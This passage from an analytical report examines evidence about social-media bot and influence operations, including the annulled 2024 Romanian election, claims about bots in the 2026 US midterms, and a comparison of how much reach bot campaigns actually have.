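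In February 2026 a European Commission spokesperson called TikTok "extremely cooperative" with the Commission's investigation into the election (Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election* (2026)). Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness a danger to democracy (Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)). DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reported that the Commission was still asking for evidence that October and that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its turnover. The preliminary findings the Commission issued against TikTok in November concern the feed's effects on mental health (Europa FM's *Platforma TikTok, vizată de o investigație a Comisiei Europene* (2026)).

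Georgescu's trial for an attempted coup had its second hearing on 28 September 2026, according to *Călin Georgescu îl atacă pe Siegfried Mureșan* (Stoian, 2026). In November an appeal court placed him under house arrest in a separate fraud case worth over €1 million, according to *2024* (Elbers, 2026). A conviction in either case would not by itself establish who ran the TikTok accounts.

On 27 November 2026, a year and a half after promising a report on the annulment, President Dan said that the Court had annulled the vote over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He then clarified that he meant the legal grounds and that Russia might still have tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026). He had also suggested that there might be no separate report, but on 3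 December he said that the report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He had still not published it by 6 December, the second anniversary of the annulment (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026).

### The case for annulment

The best argument for the Court's ruling rests on election law and does not depend on bots or Russia. The law requires candidates to declare their spending and advertisers to label political advertising. Georgescu declared zero spending, while others paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to people who promoted him. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) lists the three grounds that Dan's office gives for the ruling: opaque use of algorithms and funding, unlabelled advertising, and the declaration of zero spending.

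Dan's office concedes that the evidence was incomplete in December 2024 because there was too little time to verify it, but says that later checks have confirmed it. It also argues that the Court only had to establish a serious distortion of the electoral process, not measure the campaign's effect on votes. Requiring that measurement would make the law almost unenforceable, since researchers have struggled for years to isolate the effect of online manipulation on votes. If the judges had waited, Romania might have elected a president through a process they later found unlawful.

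The office has weaker evidence when it infers an effect of the false engagement from Georgescu's rise from 3% to 23% in two weeks. The rise followed both false engagement and genuine enthusiasm, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

### The case against

The Court annulled the results four days after confirming them. In between, the president had declassified intelligence notes containing assertions that nobody outside the agencies had tested. *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), a commentary on the German legal site Verfassungsblog, calls the decision extreme and deeply concerning for a state under the rule of law.

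Critics also object to annulment as the remedy, since prosecutors can charge people who break campaign finance law, and regulators can fine platforms, without cancelling everyone's vote. The payments do not prove that Georgescu broke the law himself, because the intelligence note does not show that he arranged Peșchir's gifts or knew of them. Brussels Signal argues that investigators should have examined every candidate in the same way, and TikTok's finding that covert networks had supported several of them supports that objection.

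Opposition to the annulment extends beyond Georgescu's supporters. Lasconi, who would have faced him in the run-off, still condemns the decision and thinks citizens will never learn the truth (Mocanu 2026, *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la primul tur al prezidențialelor anulate*). The Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), an opposition party, published its own critical report in November 2026, which Dan's office dismissed as adding nothing to the legal debate. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) notes that Romania still lacks a full official explanation, with concrete evidence, of who intervened and how.

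In 2024 officials presented the annulment as a defence against manipulation and possible Russian interference, whereas Dan's office now stresses money and labelling. Those grounds are easier to prove, but they make it harder to justify the annulment as an answer to a foreign attack. The change also leaves the network of 25,000 accounts, the most widely repeated part of the story, with the least public evidence.

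## The 2026 US midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress and many state governors on 3 November 2026. Researchers looking for bots had far less data than in 2016, because X no longer gave them free access. Many claims about bots during the campaign came from journalists, companies and politicians, often with little evidence that outsiders could check.

### Celebrity clips with inflated view counts

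In early September, AI-made clips on X showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appearing to attack the Democratic Party. Bloomberg reported in October that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the clips' view counts, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, had found some of these clips a month earlier. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos that the project collected. They appeared in pairs in at least eight posts on 11 and 12 September, with the CNN logo and the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. In most, an impersonated celebrity claimed to have learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that voting for them was impossible. Every clip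 ended with a request to share it.

Antibot4Navalny attributes the posts to a network it calls Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll, because the accounts hide behind one another. It sent links to the original posts to The Insider, which withheld them to avoid spreading the videos, so readers cannot check the attribution. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) adds in its headline that US intelligence blames Russia for the clips, but the article does not fully support this. Two Democratic members of Congress had described a classified report on Russia's use of AI to discredit candidates, but none of their quoted remarks to Politico concern the celebrity clips.

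According to Meduza's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped moving. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. This pattern is the evidence that the views were inflated, since a real audience of that size would not stop watching all at once or react so little. Some of the Iranian videos posted by PRISONBREAK had a similar mismatch between views and likes.

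The pattern does not show who ran the bots, because anyone can buy views. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that advises the alliance, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 purchased likes, views and other reactions. The centre found that such services remain cheap, and that platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts it identified. The maker of a clip and the owner of the bots may also be in different countries. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found a Chinese bot network amplifying apparently Russian videos about the previous US election. The videos resembled the work of the Matryoshka campaign, also known as Operation Overload.

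### Why a false count can matter

The same network targeted German state elections in September 2026. Bernhard (2026), in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, found that it reached hardly anyone, although X displayed tens of thousands of views. Many of its fake German news reports were in English, and some of the accompanying posts were in Spanish or Japanese, which made them poorly suited to persuading German voters. The network also emailed newsrooms and fact-checkers about its own fakes and asked them to investigate.

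Experts and the German interior ministry concluded that the operators want journalists and politicians to mention the fakes, since mentions bring the fakes an audience. False view counts help, because an editor who sees 200,000 views may decide that the public has already seen a clip and needs a correction. The correction then introduces the clip to people who had never heard of it. Bernhard describes this as a dilemma for the media, because ignoring the fakes leaves them unexposed. The coverage of the celebrity clips may well have reached more people than the clips did.

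A false count can also mislead the few people who do see a post. Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in Georgetown University's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* that fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is. Deilmann's *Gekaufte Mehrheit* (2026) cites a study for a German media regulator, which found that users often cannot tell when software has produced that popularity. High counts might also lead X's ranking system to show a clip to more people, but that probably did not happen with these clips, because their views stopped after an hour.

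### From invented stories to Google searches

On 20 October, videos on X falsely accused James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post gained more than 1.3 million views. Researchers at Clemson University and the analysis companies Graphika and Alethea attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a campaign linked to Russian military intelligence.

Storm-1516's operators invent a story, publish it somewhere obscure, and pay influencers with real followers to repeat it until other people spread it unprompted, a method researchers call narrative laundering. Meduza calls Storm-1516 a bot network, but *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an early report on the campaign, found that it did not depend mainly on fake personas. Viginum, a French government agency, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and did not find widespread use of bots.

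Researchers have measured how much attention the campaign gained, which makes it useful for comparison. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) followed 11 invented stories from July 2023 to December 2024. Each alleged that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife had bought a luxury such as a yacht, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery.

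These stories were unusually easy to trace. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and the Zelenskys together before, and it was hard to discuss that story without the word "Cartier". For each story, the researchers measured the weekly share of X posts about the couple that contained its keywords, from four weeks before the week of its release to four weeks after. They did the same for Google searches, using Google's index of search interest. They then compared the release week and each later week with the story's average before release. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the method mostly needs counts of posts rather than the posts themselves, which made it possible despite X's restrictions on data.

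A keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk a story, so the researchers also had a language model read 40,000 randomly selected posts about Zelensky and mark those that accused him of corruption, leaving out fact-checks.

| | X posts with a story's keywords | X posts implying corruption | Google searches with a story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before release | Below 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
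| Week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 points | No significant change | +2.5 points |
| Two weeks later | No significant change | No significant change | +0.8 points |
| Three and four weeks later | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

X carried about 75,000 posts a day about the Zelenskys, so 7.6% of an average week's posts would be roughly 40,000. The stories mostly added to other accusations of corruption rather than replacing them, since the total in the second column rose by almost as much as the stories' own share.

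Most of the effect lasted a week. Warren and colleagues calculate that over the whole 18 months, just over 11% of posts were about corruption, compared with 10.2% had there been no campaign, a relative increase of about 10%. They also estimate that the campaign influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period, but this assumes that its other stories, which they did not measure, did as well as these 11.

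#### Attention and belief

None of these figures shows that anyone believed the stories. A person who searches for "Zelensky Bugatti" has noticed the claim but may be checking it or sharing a joke about it. Warren and colleagues measure attention because they think it can matter even if opinions stay the same. They draw on agenda-setting research, which holds that the media influence which subjects people think about. If a politician's supporters seem to be talking constantly about Ukrainian corruption, the politician may respond, whatever the supporters privately believe. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine, but she already opposed that funding, so her use of the story isn't evidence that it influenced her.

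Attention may also partly explain why large campaigns have had small measured effects. The studies of Russian trolls in 2016 compared people who had received the trolls' posts with people who had not. If a story spreads through the wider conversation, both groups hear it, and comparing them will miss its effect. This limits what the studies could detect, but it does not show that they missed an effect.

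The evidence that the stories caused the extra attention is fairly strong. The keywords were almost absent beforehand and became more common after the release of all 11 stories, and the result for the first week held up under a stricter statistical test suited to small samples. The corruption measure is less reliable because the language model found only 58% of the posts that human coders judged to imply corruption, and unrelated news in the same week could also have affected the total.

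Some of the X posts could have come from bots. The researchers repeated the analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers and got similar or larger effects. This check would not exclude bots with many followers, but the rise in Google searches suggests that real people noticed the stories. The paid influencers' own posts also count towards the share on X, though not towards the searches. The study ended almost two years before the midterms, so it cannot show what the Talarico videos achieved.

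### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

On 27 August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". They complained that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that data support many of these concerns.

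X published screenshots of some posts but named no accounts or operators. It did not explain how it had linked the accounts to China, how many people had seen the posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, checked part of the claim by searching a Clemson database of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Many linked to local news about an electricity auction, and others carried AI-made cartoons of data centre owners getting rich. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

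Posts without engagement may still have been viewed, and a search for one hashtag will not have found all 200 accounts. But X presumably chose its screenshots to illustrate the problem, so the accounts in them were unlikely to be the least important. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

The news coverage gave a different impression. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) mentions the 200 accounts, but its headline describes the whole farm as posting against data centres. According to TechRadar's headline, the posts went to "thousands of followers", although its article notes that X gave no figures for reach. Even Stan's article, the most sceptical of the three, had a page title saying that X blamed the bots for fuelling the backlash, when X had claimed only that the posts could manipulate the debate.

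There is separate evidence that people in China have tried to influence this debate. In June, OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write criticism of American data centres. The users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and often asked for answers in English. This evidence does not show that the criticism reached an audience.

Outsiders could once examine such claims much more closely. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, writes that Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, before the 2022 midterms. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. DiResta worked on many such analyses and has an interest in defending them, but the comparison is sound, because researchers in 2022 could count the likes on every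 tweet, whereas Linvill in 2026 had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot.

### One in four replies in Georgia

On the night before the vote, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported that bots might be writing many of the comments about Georgia's race for governor. Its report, *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), cites Cyabra, a company that analyses online activity for signs of manipulation. Cyabra found that, in periods including the week of a debate, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, and they attacked both candidates. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, where they were or what they wanted.

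Cyabra sells this kind of analysis, and its chief marketing officer spoke for it in the report. That is a reason to want more evidence than the company gave the station, though it doesn't make the number wrong. "Up to" one in four is also a peak, and the report does not include an average for the campaign.

People who argue about politics for hours write a disproportionate number of replies, so mistaking even a few of them for bots would inflate the figure. If a detector caught 90% of the replies from fake accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, a measured share of 25% would mean a true share of about 19%. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, the true share would be about 7%.

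During a debate, posting within seconds of one another is weak evidence that accounts are coordinated. If viewers send 7,200 replies in an hour, two arrive every second on average. Accounts that repeatedly reply to the same posts in the same order would be more suspicious.

To verify the claim, outsiders would need the list of accounts and the rules Cyabra used to classify them. They would also need to know whose posts the replies answered and how many replies there were in total. Someone independent could then check by hand a random sample of the flagged accounts and a sample that Cyabra had judged genuine. X could run a further check by comparing login records, which might also show who ran the accounts.

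### The bots that supposedly went silent

Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres in Russia belonging to Yandex, the country's main search company. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian bots posing as supporters of Donald Trump, of Reform UK and of the German far-right party AfD. Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views between them, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

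The main evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. By 11 October, automated traffic Cloudflare saw from Yandex had dropped 99.6% from its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from Yandex's web crawler, a program that visits websites so the search engine can list them. Crawlers are also called bots, but they have no social media accounts. Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, attributes much of the confusion to this double meaning.

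The claim expanded as people shared it. One post, with 674,000 views, put Reform UK's logo beside the chart and claimed the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted another chart, with no named source, showing a 56% fall in activity around the AfD. He said the fall would be telling if confirmed. *Le Parisien*, a French newspaper, reported his claim a day later, under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity. Zelensky, a target of Storm-1516, remarked that it felt easier to breathe on social media.

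Graphika compared posting before and after the strikes. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in the AfD-related communities it tracks published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. The 4% fall was ordinary, since the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from week to week in the previous 11 weeks. Graphika found no notable drop among Trump or Reform UK supporters either. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

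This is good evidence against a collapse but weaker evidence that no Russian bots went quiet, because a few dozen accounts could disappear from a community of a thousand without being noticeable amid such large weekly changes. In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, Holnburger (2026) also finds the viral charts misleading but thinks the strikes may have had some effect.

Many people sincerely reported calmer replies. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, finds that the evidence does not support the claim that Russian bots went silent, and that shrinking access to data makes such claims harder to check. DiResta also points out, in a passage quoted in Heer (2026), *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, that much of the apparent confirmation consisted of anecdotes about how social media feels. People who have just read that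 the bots are gone are likely to notice a quiet evening and take it as proof.

The story was also attractive because it implied that many hostile opponents were not real. Heer objects that blaming foreign campaigns for online abuse makes the other causes harder to confront, since much of the abuse comes from people's own neighbours. Treating accounts as foreign because they went silent could mislabel thousands of real voters as foreign agents.

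A better test would follow accounts that researchers had already tied to a Russian operation and count their posts before and after the strikes. As of 12 October, the day *Le Parisien* published its story, America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), an online tracker of the claim, had found no count showing a drop in Russian activity on social media.

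## What the cases share in strategy and reach, and where they differ

The documented operations range from a two-day flood of protest hashtags to three years of tweets about vaccines. In the table, a word in brackets after the operator shows how strong the evidence for the attribution is. The figures for shares and reach are as published, including those that later researchers disputed.

| Case | Domain | Operator | Main strategy | Share of accounts or posts | Measured reach |
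|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian election hashtags, 2011 | Unrest | Unknown | Hashtag flooding | 55% of accounts, a third of tweets | Search results only, not readers |
| Syrian botnet, 2012 | Unrest | Unknown | State news and off-topic posts under a hashtag | 130 accounts | 15 of its top posts had any outside reposts |
| #YaMeCanse, Mexico, 2014 | Unrest | Government suspected (weak) | Hashtag flooding | 4% to 5% of accounts | Not measured |
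| US election, all suspected bots, 2016 | Politics | Unknown, probably many | Amplification | 15% of accounts, 19% of tweets | People reposted them about as often as other people |
| Automated accounts linked to Russia, 2016 | Politics | Unnamed, in Russia (fair) | Posts about the election | 50,258 accounts | A third of 1% of the election tweets people saw |
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 (trolls, not bots) | Politics | Internet Research Agency (strong) | Invented Americans | 3,841 accounts | 1% of survey respondents received 70% of exposures |
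| Catalan referendum, 2017 | Unrest | Unknown | Reposts and mentions | A third to 40% of accounts | Not measured |
| Extinction Rebellion, 2019 | Unrest | Unknown | Reposts and replies | 47% of accounts | About 1% of people replied to or quoted a bot |
| Vaccine tweets, 2017 to 2019 | Health | Unknown | No common strategy | Just under 4% of accounts | None for the median user |
| COVID-19 debate, 2020 | Health | Unknown | Templated conspiracy posts | 45% of accounts, from unpublished data | Not measured |
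| Accounts attacking Sinovac, 2020 to 2021 | Health | US military (strong) | Fake personas | At least 300 accounts | Not measured |
| FTSE 100 tweets, 2015 to 2018 | Markets | Unknown | Mostly advertising | 5% of tweets | Very small link with share prices |
| Cashtag piggybacking, 2017 | Markets | Unknown | Borrowing famous cashtags | 71% of accounts in the 100 largest bursts | Not measured |
| fox8, 2023 | Markets | Unknown | AI-written posts and replies | 1,140 accounts | 74 followers on average |
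| RT bot farm, 2022 to 2024 | Politics | RT employees and an FSB officer (strong, but untested at trial) | Invented Westerners | 968 accounts | 23 followers for one account |
| Romanian TikTok networks, 2024 | Politics | Unknown | False support for candidates | Over 27,000 accounts in the largest | Not measured |
| PRISONBREAK, 2025 (probably run by people) | Unrest | Israeli government or contractor suspected (moderate) | AI-made videos, calls to revolt | 53 accounts | 20,000 to 60,000 displayed views for some videos |
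| Celebrity clips on X, 2026 | Politics | Russian network suspected (weak) | Inflated view counts | Unknown | 200,000 displayed views, almost no likes |
| Data-centre posts on X, 2026 | Politics | Unnamed, in China according to X (weak) | Complaints about energy bills | About 200 accounts | At least 59 accounts had no engagement |

Nine cases have a percentage in the share column, but no one knows who ran the bots in any of them. The three cases with strong evidence about the operator have only a count of accounts. Studies of public data cannot show who controlled the accounts, while insiders, prosecutors and platforms seldom publish the size of the surrounding debate, which is needed to calculate a share.

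In the reach column, only three rows show how many posts real users saw or could have seen, and two of those concern Russian accounts in 2016.

### Five aims of political bots

Ferrara summarises a list of aims from work by Samuel Woolley, Philip Howard and Ryan Calo on political bots:

- manufacturing consensus, by making a politician or party look more popular than it is;
- bolstering particular voices, by giving them a larger platform;
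- deepening polarisation, by making an issue more inflammatory;
- creating confusion, by posting rumours and false information;
- gaming the systems that rank and recommend posts.

He adds that bots in health debates behave similarly. Some of the aims fit the health, protest and market cases well, but others hardly fit.

Faking consensus is at least as useful in markets as in politics. Someone thinking of buying an obscure coin wants to know whether other people are buying it, so fake investors are a large part of the sales pitch. The evidence for this strategy is weaker in the health cases. The pro-vaccine bots of 2015 repeated an opinion that most people already held, and nobody has identified an organiser behind them. The Syrian botnet does not fit this pattern, because its accounts expressed few opinions.

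That botnet is a better example of bolstering a voice, since most of its accounts reposted a single news feed. fox8 did the same for cryptocurrency accounts, and Yang and colleagues cite a study of bots that followed unverified Twitter users who called themselves journalists. How much such help matters depends on the audience the account already has. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) measures this with "coordination reliance", the proportion of an account's reposts that come from one coordinated group. If 900 of an account's 1,000 reposts come from one group, its reliance is 0.9. If the account has 90,000 reposts, the same 900 give a reliance of 0.01, and losing the group would barely reduce its total. The study found both kinds of account in the debate about the war.

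There is little good evidence that bots, as opposed to trolls, try to polarise people. It was trolls who used a single hashtag to argue both sides of the vaccine question, and the Catalan bots mostly repeated the sentiment of the accounts around them. People promoting shares have no reason to polarise, since they want everyone to agree.

"Creating confusion" covers two different activities. Some of the conspiracy tweets of 2020 spread false claims about the virus, as the list describes. The Russian flood of 2011 made few claims of any kind and instead blocked a channel that people were using. The list has no category for this aim, although the 2011 flood is one of the clearest documented uses of a botnet.

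A channel can also fill up without anyone meaning to block it, as probably happened when advertisements buried news of the Chinese protests in 2022. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined a similar coincidence in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, a study of accounts on X that posted mainly in Chinese, although X had classified the posts as Japanese. Posting by coordinated accounts in this group jumped two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai on 11 November 2024.

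Only 3 of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 posts contained words for the attack, compared with 1,363 of 431,980 posts by other Chinese-language users. On 8 November, X had changed how it pays people for popular posts, and words about the payments were seven times as common among the coordinated accounts. Ichikawa and colleagues call the finding tentative. Posting by ordinary Chinese-language users also rose about sevenfold that day, so a fault in the data collection could explain part of the jump.

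Bots game ranking systems in every domain, but more as a method than an aim. A stock promoter wants to rank high in the search results for $AAPL because possible buyers look there. A campaign can use the same method to manufacture consensus or bolster a voice, so one operation often fits several items on the list.

The list, which was made for politics, also leaves out profit. That was the likely motive for cashtag piggybacking, fox8, the Chinese escort advertisements and the trade in fake likes, which together make up a large part of the record.

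### Borrowing an audience

A new bot has no readers, and the most common solution is to attach it to something that already has an audience. Bots in Russia used a protest hashtag, and those in the market cases used a well-known cashtag. One account in 2016 used Trump's handle, and conspiracy accounts in 2020 used news of the virus. The technique works with any message, which is probably why it appears in every domain.

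Replying to a well-known person is the most direct way to reach that person's audience, because anyone who opens the original post may scroll down to the reply. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, studied groups of accounts that replied together to support or harass someone on Twitter. Their main targets were journalists, news organisations, officials and politicians. The researchers trained one program to recognise tweets under attack and another to recognise the attacking accounts, with AUC scores of 0.88 and 0.97 respectively. They suggest monitoring the usual targets to detect campaigns early. Prominent people may be overrepresented among the known targets, since harassment of unknown people would attract less attention.

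Language models suit the tactic of replying to real users' posts because each reply has to respond to a different post. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found at least 686 accounts that used language models to write conservative replies to posts about the 2024 American elections. The accounts posted more than 130,000 times in about six months. But simpler methods still work. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes accounts that pasted duplicated text under politicians' posts to promote two hashtags attacking Qatar.

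Orlando and colleagues list replies of this kind among four tactics that researchers have repeatedly found in influence operations, along with posting in unison, flooding hashtags, and forming rings of accounts that repost one another. They add that the accounts, some run by people and some by software, tended to follow a script and did not adapt. Reposting rings appear in the Syrian and cashtag cases as well as in politics.

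Other tactics stay within one domain because they depend on what the audience needs. Protesters may rely on a single hashtag for a few hours, so flooding it until it is unreadable does immediate harm. A parent with a question about vaccines can wait a day or ask a doctor, and the documented cases include no comparable flood in a health debate. Cryptocurrency bots steered people to Telegram groups because the scheme depended on them buying something. The network behind the celebrity clips wrote to newsrooms about its own fakes, apparently to get press coverage.

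### Why many posts can mean few readers

Bots can post a great deal and still reach few people, as in the vaccine debate, and the gap between volume and reach is wider when well-known accounts are also posting. Suppose 10,000 accounts take part in a debate on a platform where people mainly see posts from accounts they follow, and one in ten of an account's real followers sees each post.

| Made-up figures | Bots | Ordinary users | Well-known accounts |
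|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 500 | 9,400 | 100 |
| Posts per account | 60 | 7 | 42 |
| Total posts | 30,000 | 65,800 | 4,200 |
| Real followers per account | 20 | 200 | 50,000 |
| Views per post | 2 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Total views | 60,000 | 1,316,000 | 21,000,000 |

The bots write 30% of the posts but get about 0.3% of the views. Doubling their output to 120 posts each would gain the operator another 60,000 views and raise the bots' share to only about 0.5%. The operator could gain as many views if well-known accounts reposted twelve of the bots' posts. This is why operators target famous users, and why paid influencers probably did more for Storm-1516, the campaign that invents stories, than a large botnet would have.

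The example leaves out reposts by ordinary people, on which the evidence is mixed. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, a review about COVID-19, cites one study in which users reposted other people more than they reposted bots, and several others that found no difference.

In an extreme real case, Ichikawa and colleagues identified a network of 734,173 coordinated accounts, some of which may have been bots, that published about 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. Variants of one sentence made up 141 million of these posts. Among accounts that sent at least a thousand mentions, the typical coordinated account mentioned 9 different users in 2,465 posts, while the typical ordinary Chinese-language account mentioned 428 in 1,550 posts.

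More than half of the coordinated accounts' mentions went to other coordinated accounts, and about 41% went to accounts outside the Chinese-language group. Most of the reactions still came from within the network. The exception was posts with explicit sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary, which drew around 40% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language group. The researchers could trace reactions only for posts with at least a thousand reactions, so they may have missed small exchanges with real users, but half a billion posts still gained little outside attention.

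### When a program is the audience

Follower and view counts are not a reliable measure of bots' reach when the operator is trying to influence a program such as a recommendation system. If false likes lead the system to promote a video, as could have happened in Romania, the extra views belong to the video and would not be counted in the bots' own reach. No outside study has measured this effect in the documented cases.

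Social bots could also influence trading programs, but none of the market cases gives good evidence that they have. There is better evidence that people follow trading programs. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of an online cryptocurrency marketplace where traders bought more after a bot had bought. That bot influenced people by trading, not posting, so a search of social media would not have found it.

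Bots can also target a platform's payment system. Since November 2024, X has based payments to users on likes, replies and reposts from its paying subscribers. Before that, it based them on advertisements shown among the replies. Accounts that constantly react to one another might earn money under the new rule even if no human read them. Ichikawa and colleagues think the network they studied may have worked partly in this way, but they have no payment records to confirm it.

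### What counts as success

Operators with different motives need different results, and researchers have often measured something else.

| Motive | Success for the operator | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Purchases, new group members or payments | Tweets, invitations and prices, but hardly ever a sale that a bot caused |
| Distraction | People cannot find the posts they want | Search results in Russia, reposts in Syria |
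| Persuasion | Changed opinions or votes | Surveys on Russian trolls, tweets by people who had met bots |
| Appearance of support | Counts that users, journalists or politicians notice | Displayed likes and views |

How much a bot campaign's reach matters depends on its operator's goal. The Syrian operators' lack of outside reposts was a poor result if they wanted to persuade people, but it hardly mattered if they only wanted to crowd out other news.

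The person who runs the bots may also want something different from the person who pays for them. Someone who sells fake views succeeds once the counter reaches the agreed number, whether or not the views fool anyone. The buyer may want voters to believe a clip, or may only want evidence of popularity to show an employer. When a buyer hires a seller, the operation's strategy is weak evidence of the buyer's motive, because the same seller can supply both a political campaign and a casino.

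### Comparing bots and people across seven events

The largest comparison across cases covers about 5 billion tweets by 200 million users, collected from 2018 to 2021. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, combined collections on elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus, the Reopen America protests, and the superhero films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. They scored every user with BotHunter and counted those above 0.7 as bots. Bots averaged about 20% of users and peaked at 43% in the collection on the 2020 American election.

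Ng and Carley propose 20% as a baseline and suggest that a higher share is a sign of interest from bot operators. This comparison works only if the detector makes the same errors on every topic. If it caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 15% of people, it would report 20% for a debate in which the true share was about 7%. People who argue about elections all day may look more like bots than people who tweet about a film, which would push the election figure up further. Ng and Carley also report that BotHunter still flagged about 20% of users in data from 2023 to 2025, and they take this as a sign that it still works, but a steady rate of false positives would look the same.

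The bots in Ng and Carley's data posted more often than people and used more hashtags and mentions, while people replied and quoted more and attached more pictures and videos. Some of this is circular, since a detector trained on account behaviour will pick out accounts that post constantly. The findings on tone are less consistent. Bots used more abusive words in all seven events. According to the abstract, they also used more positive words, but according to the results section, people did. Bots used more emotional language overall only in the American and Canadian elections, which Ng and Carley interpret as a deliberate attempt to polarise, though word counts cannot establish intent.

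Their network analysis is more informative about reach. They examined each user's contacts, meaning everyone linked to that user by a reply, quote, mention or repost. On average, 7.3% of a person's contacts were suspected bots, much less than the 20% or so expected if people had mixed with accounts at random. This is consistent with the low exposure in the vaccine study. Among the busiest accounts in the Asian election data, the bots formed star-shaped networks, with a few accounts at the centre and many others repeating them, as in the Syrian botnet.

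### How well coordinated accounts use their position

Influence depends on an account's placement as well as its amount of contact, because one well-placed account can pass a post to thousands of people. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measured how well groups of coordinated accounts were placed. For each cascade, the branching chain of reposts that starts from a single tweet, they counted the ordinary users who had reposted directly from a coordinated account. They compared this with the highest count that the same number of accounts could have achieved anywhere in the cascade. If the accounts passed a tweet to 6 ordinary users and the best possible placement would have passed it to 60, they achieved 10% of their potential.

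In 4,116 cascades from the 2019 British general election, coordinated accounts came close to their potential mainly when the cascade was small. In larger cascades they typically reached about 10% of it. Twitter's data linked every repost to the original author, so the researchers reconstructed the chains by assuming that people reposted from the most recent reposter they followed.

Di Marco and colleagues got a different result for state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified and removed. They simulated how a message would spread through each campaign's repost network, giving every user it reached a 30% chance of passing it to each neighbour. They started the message from the campaign's own accounts, then from the same number of accounts in the densest part of the network, and then from random accounts. In many networks, the campaign's accounts spread the message about as far as the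 densest group did, and in Ecuador and most of the Iranian campaigns they spread it further. Accounts in the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally spread it less far. The number of coordinated accounts did not explain the differences.

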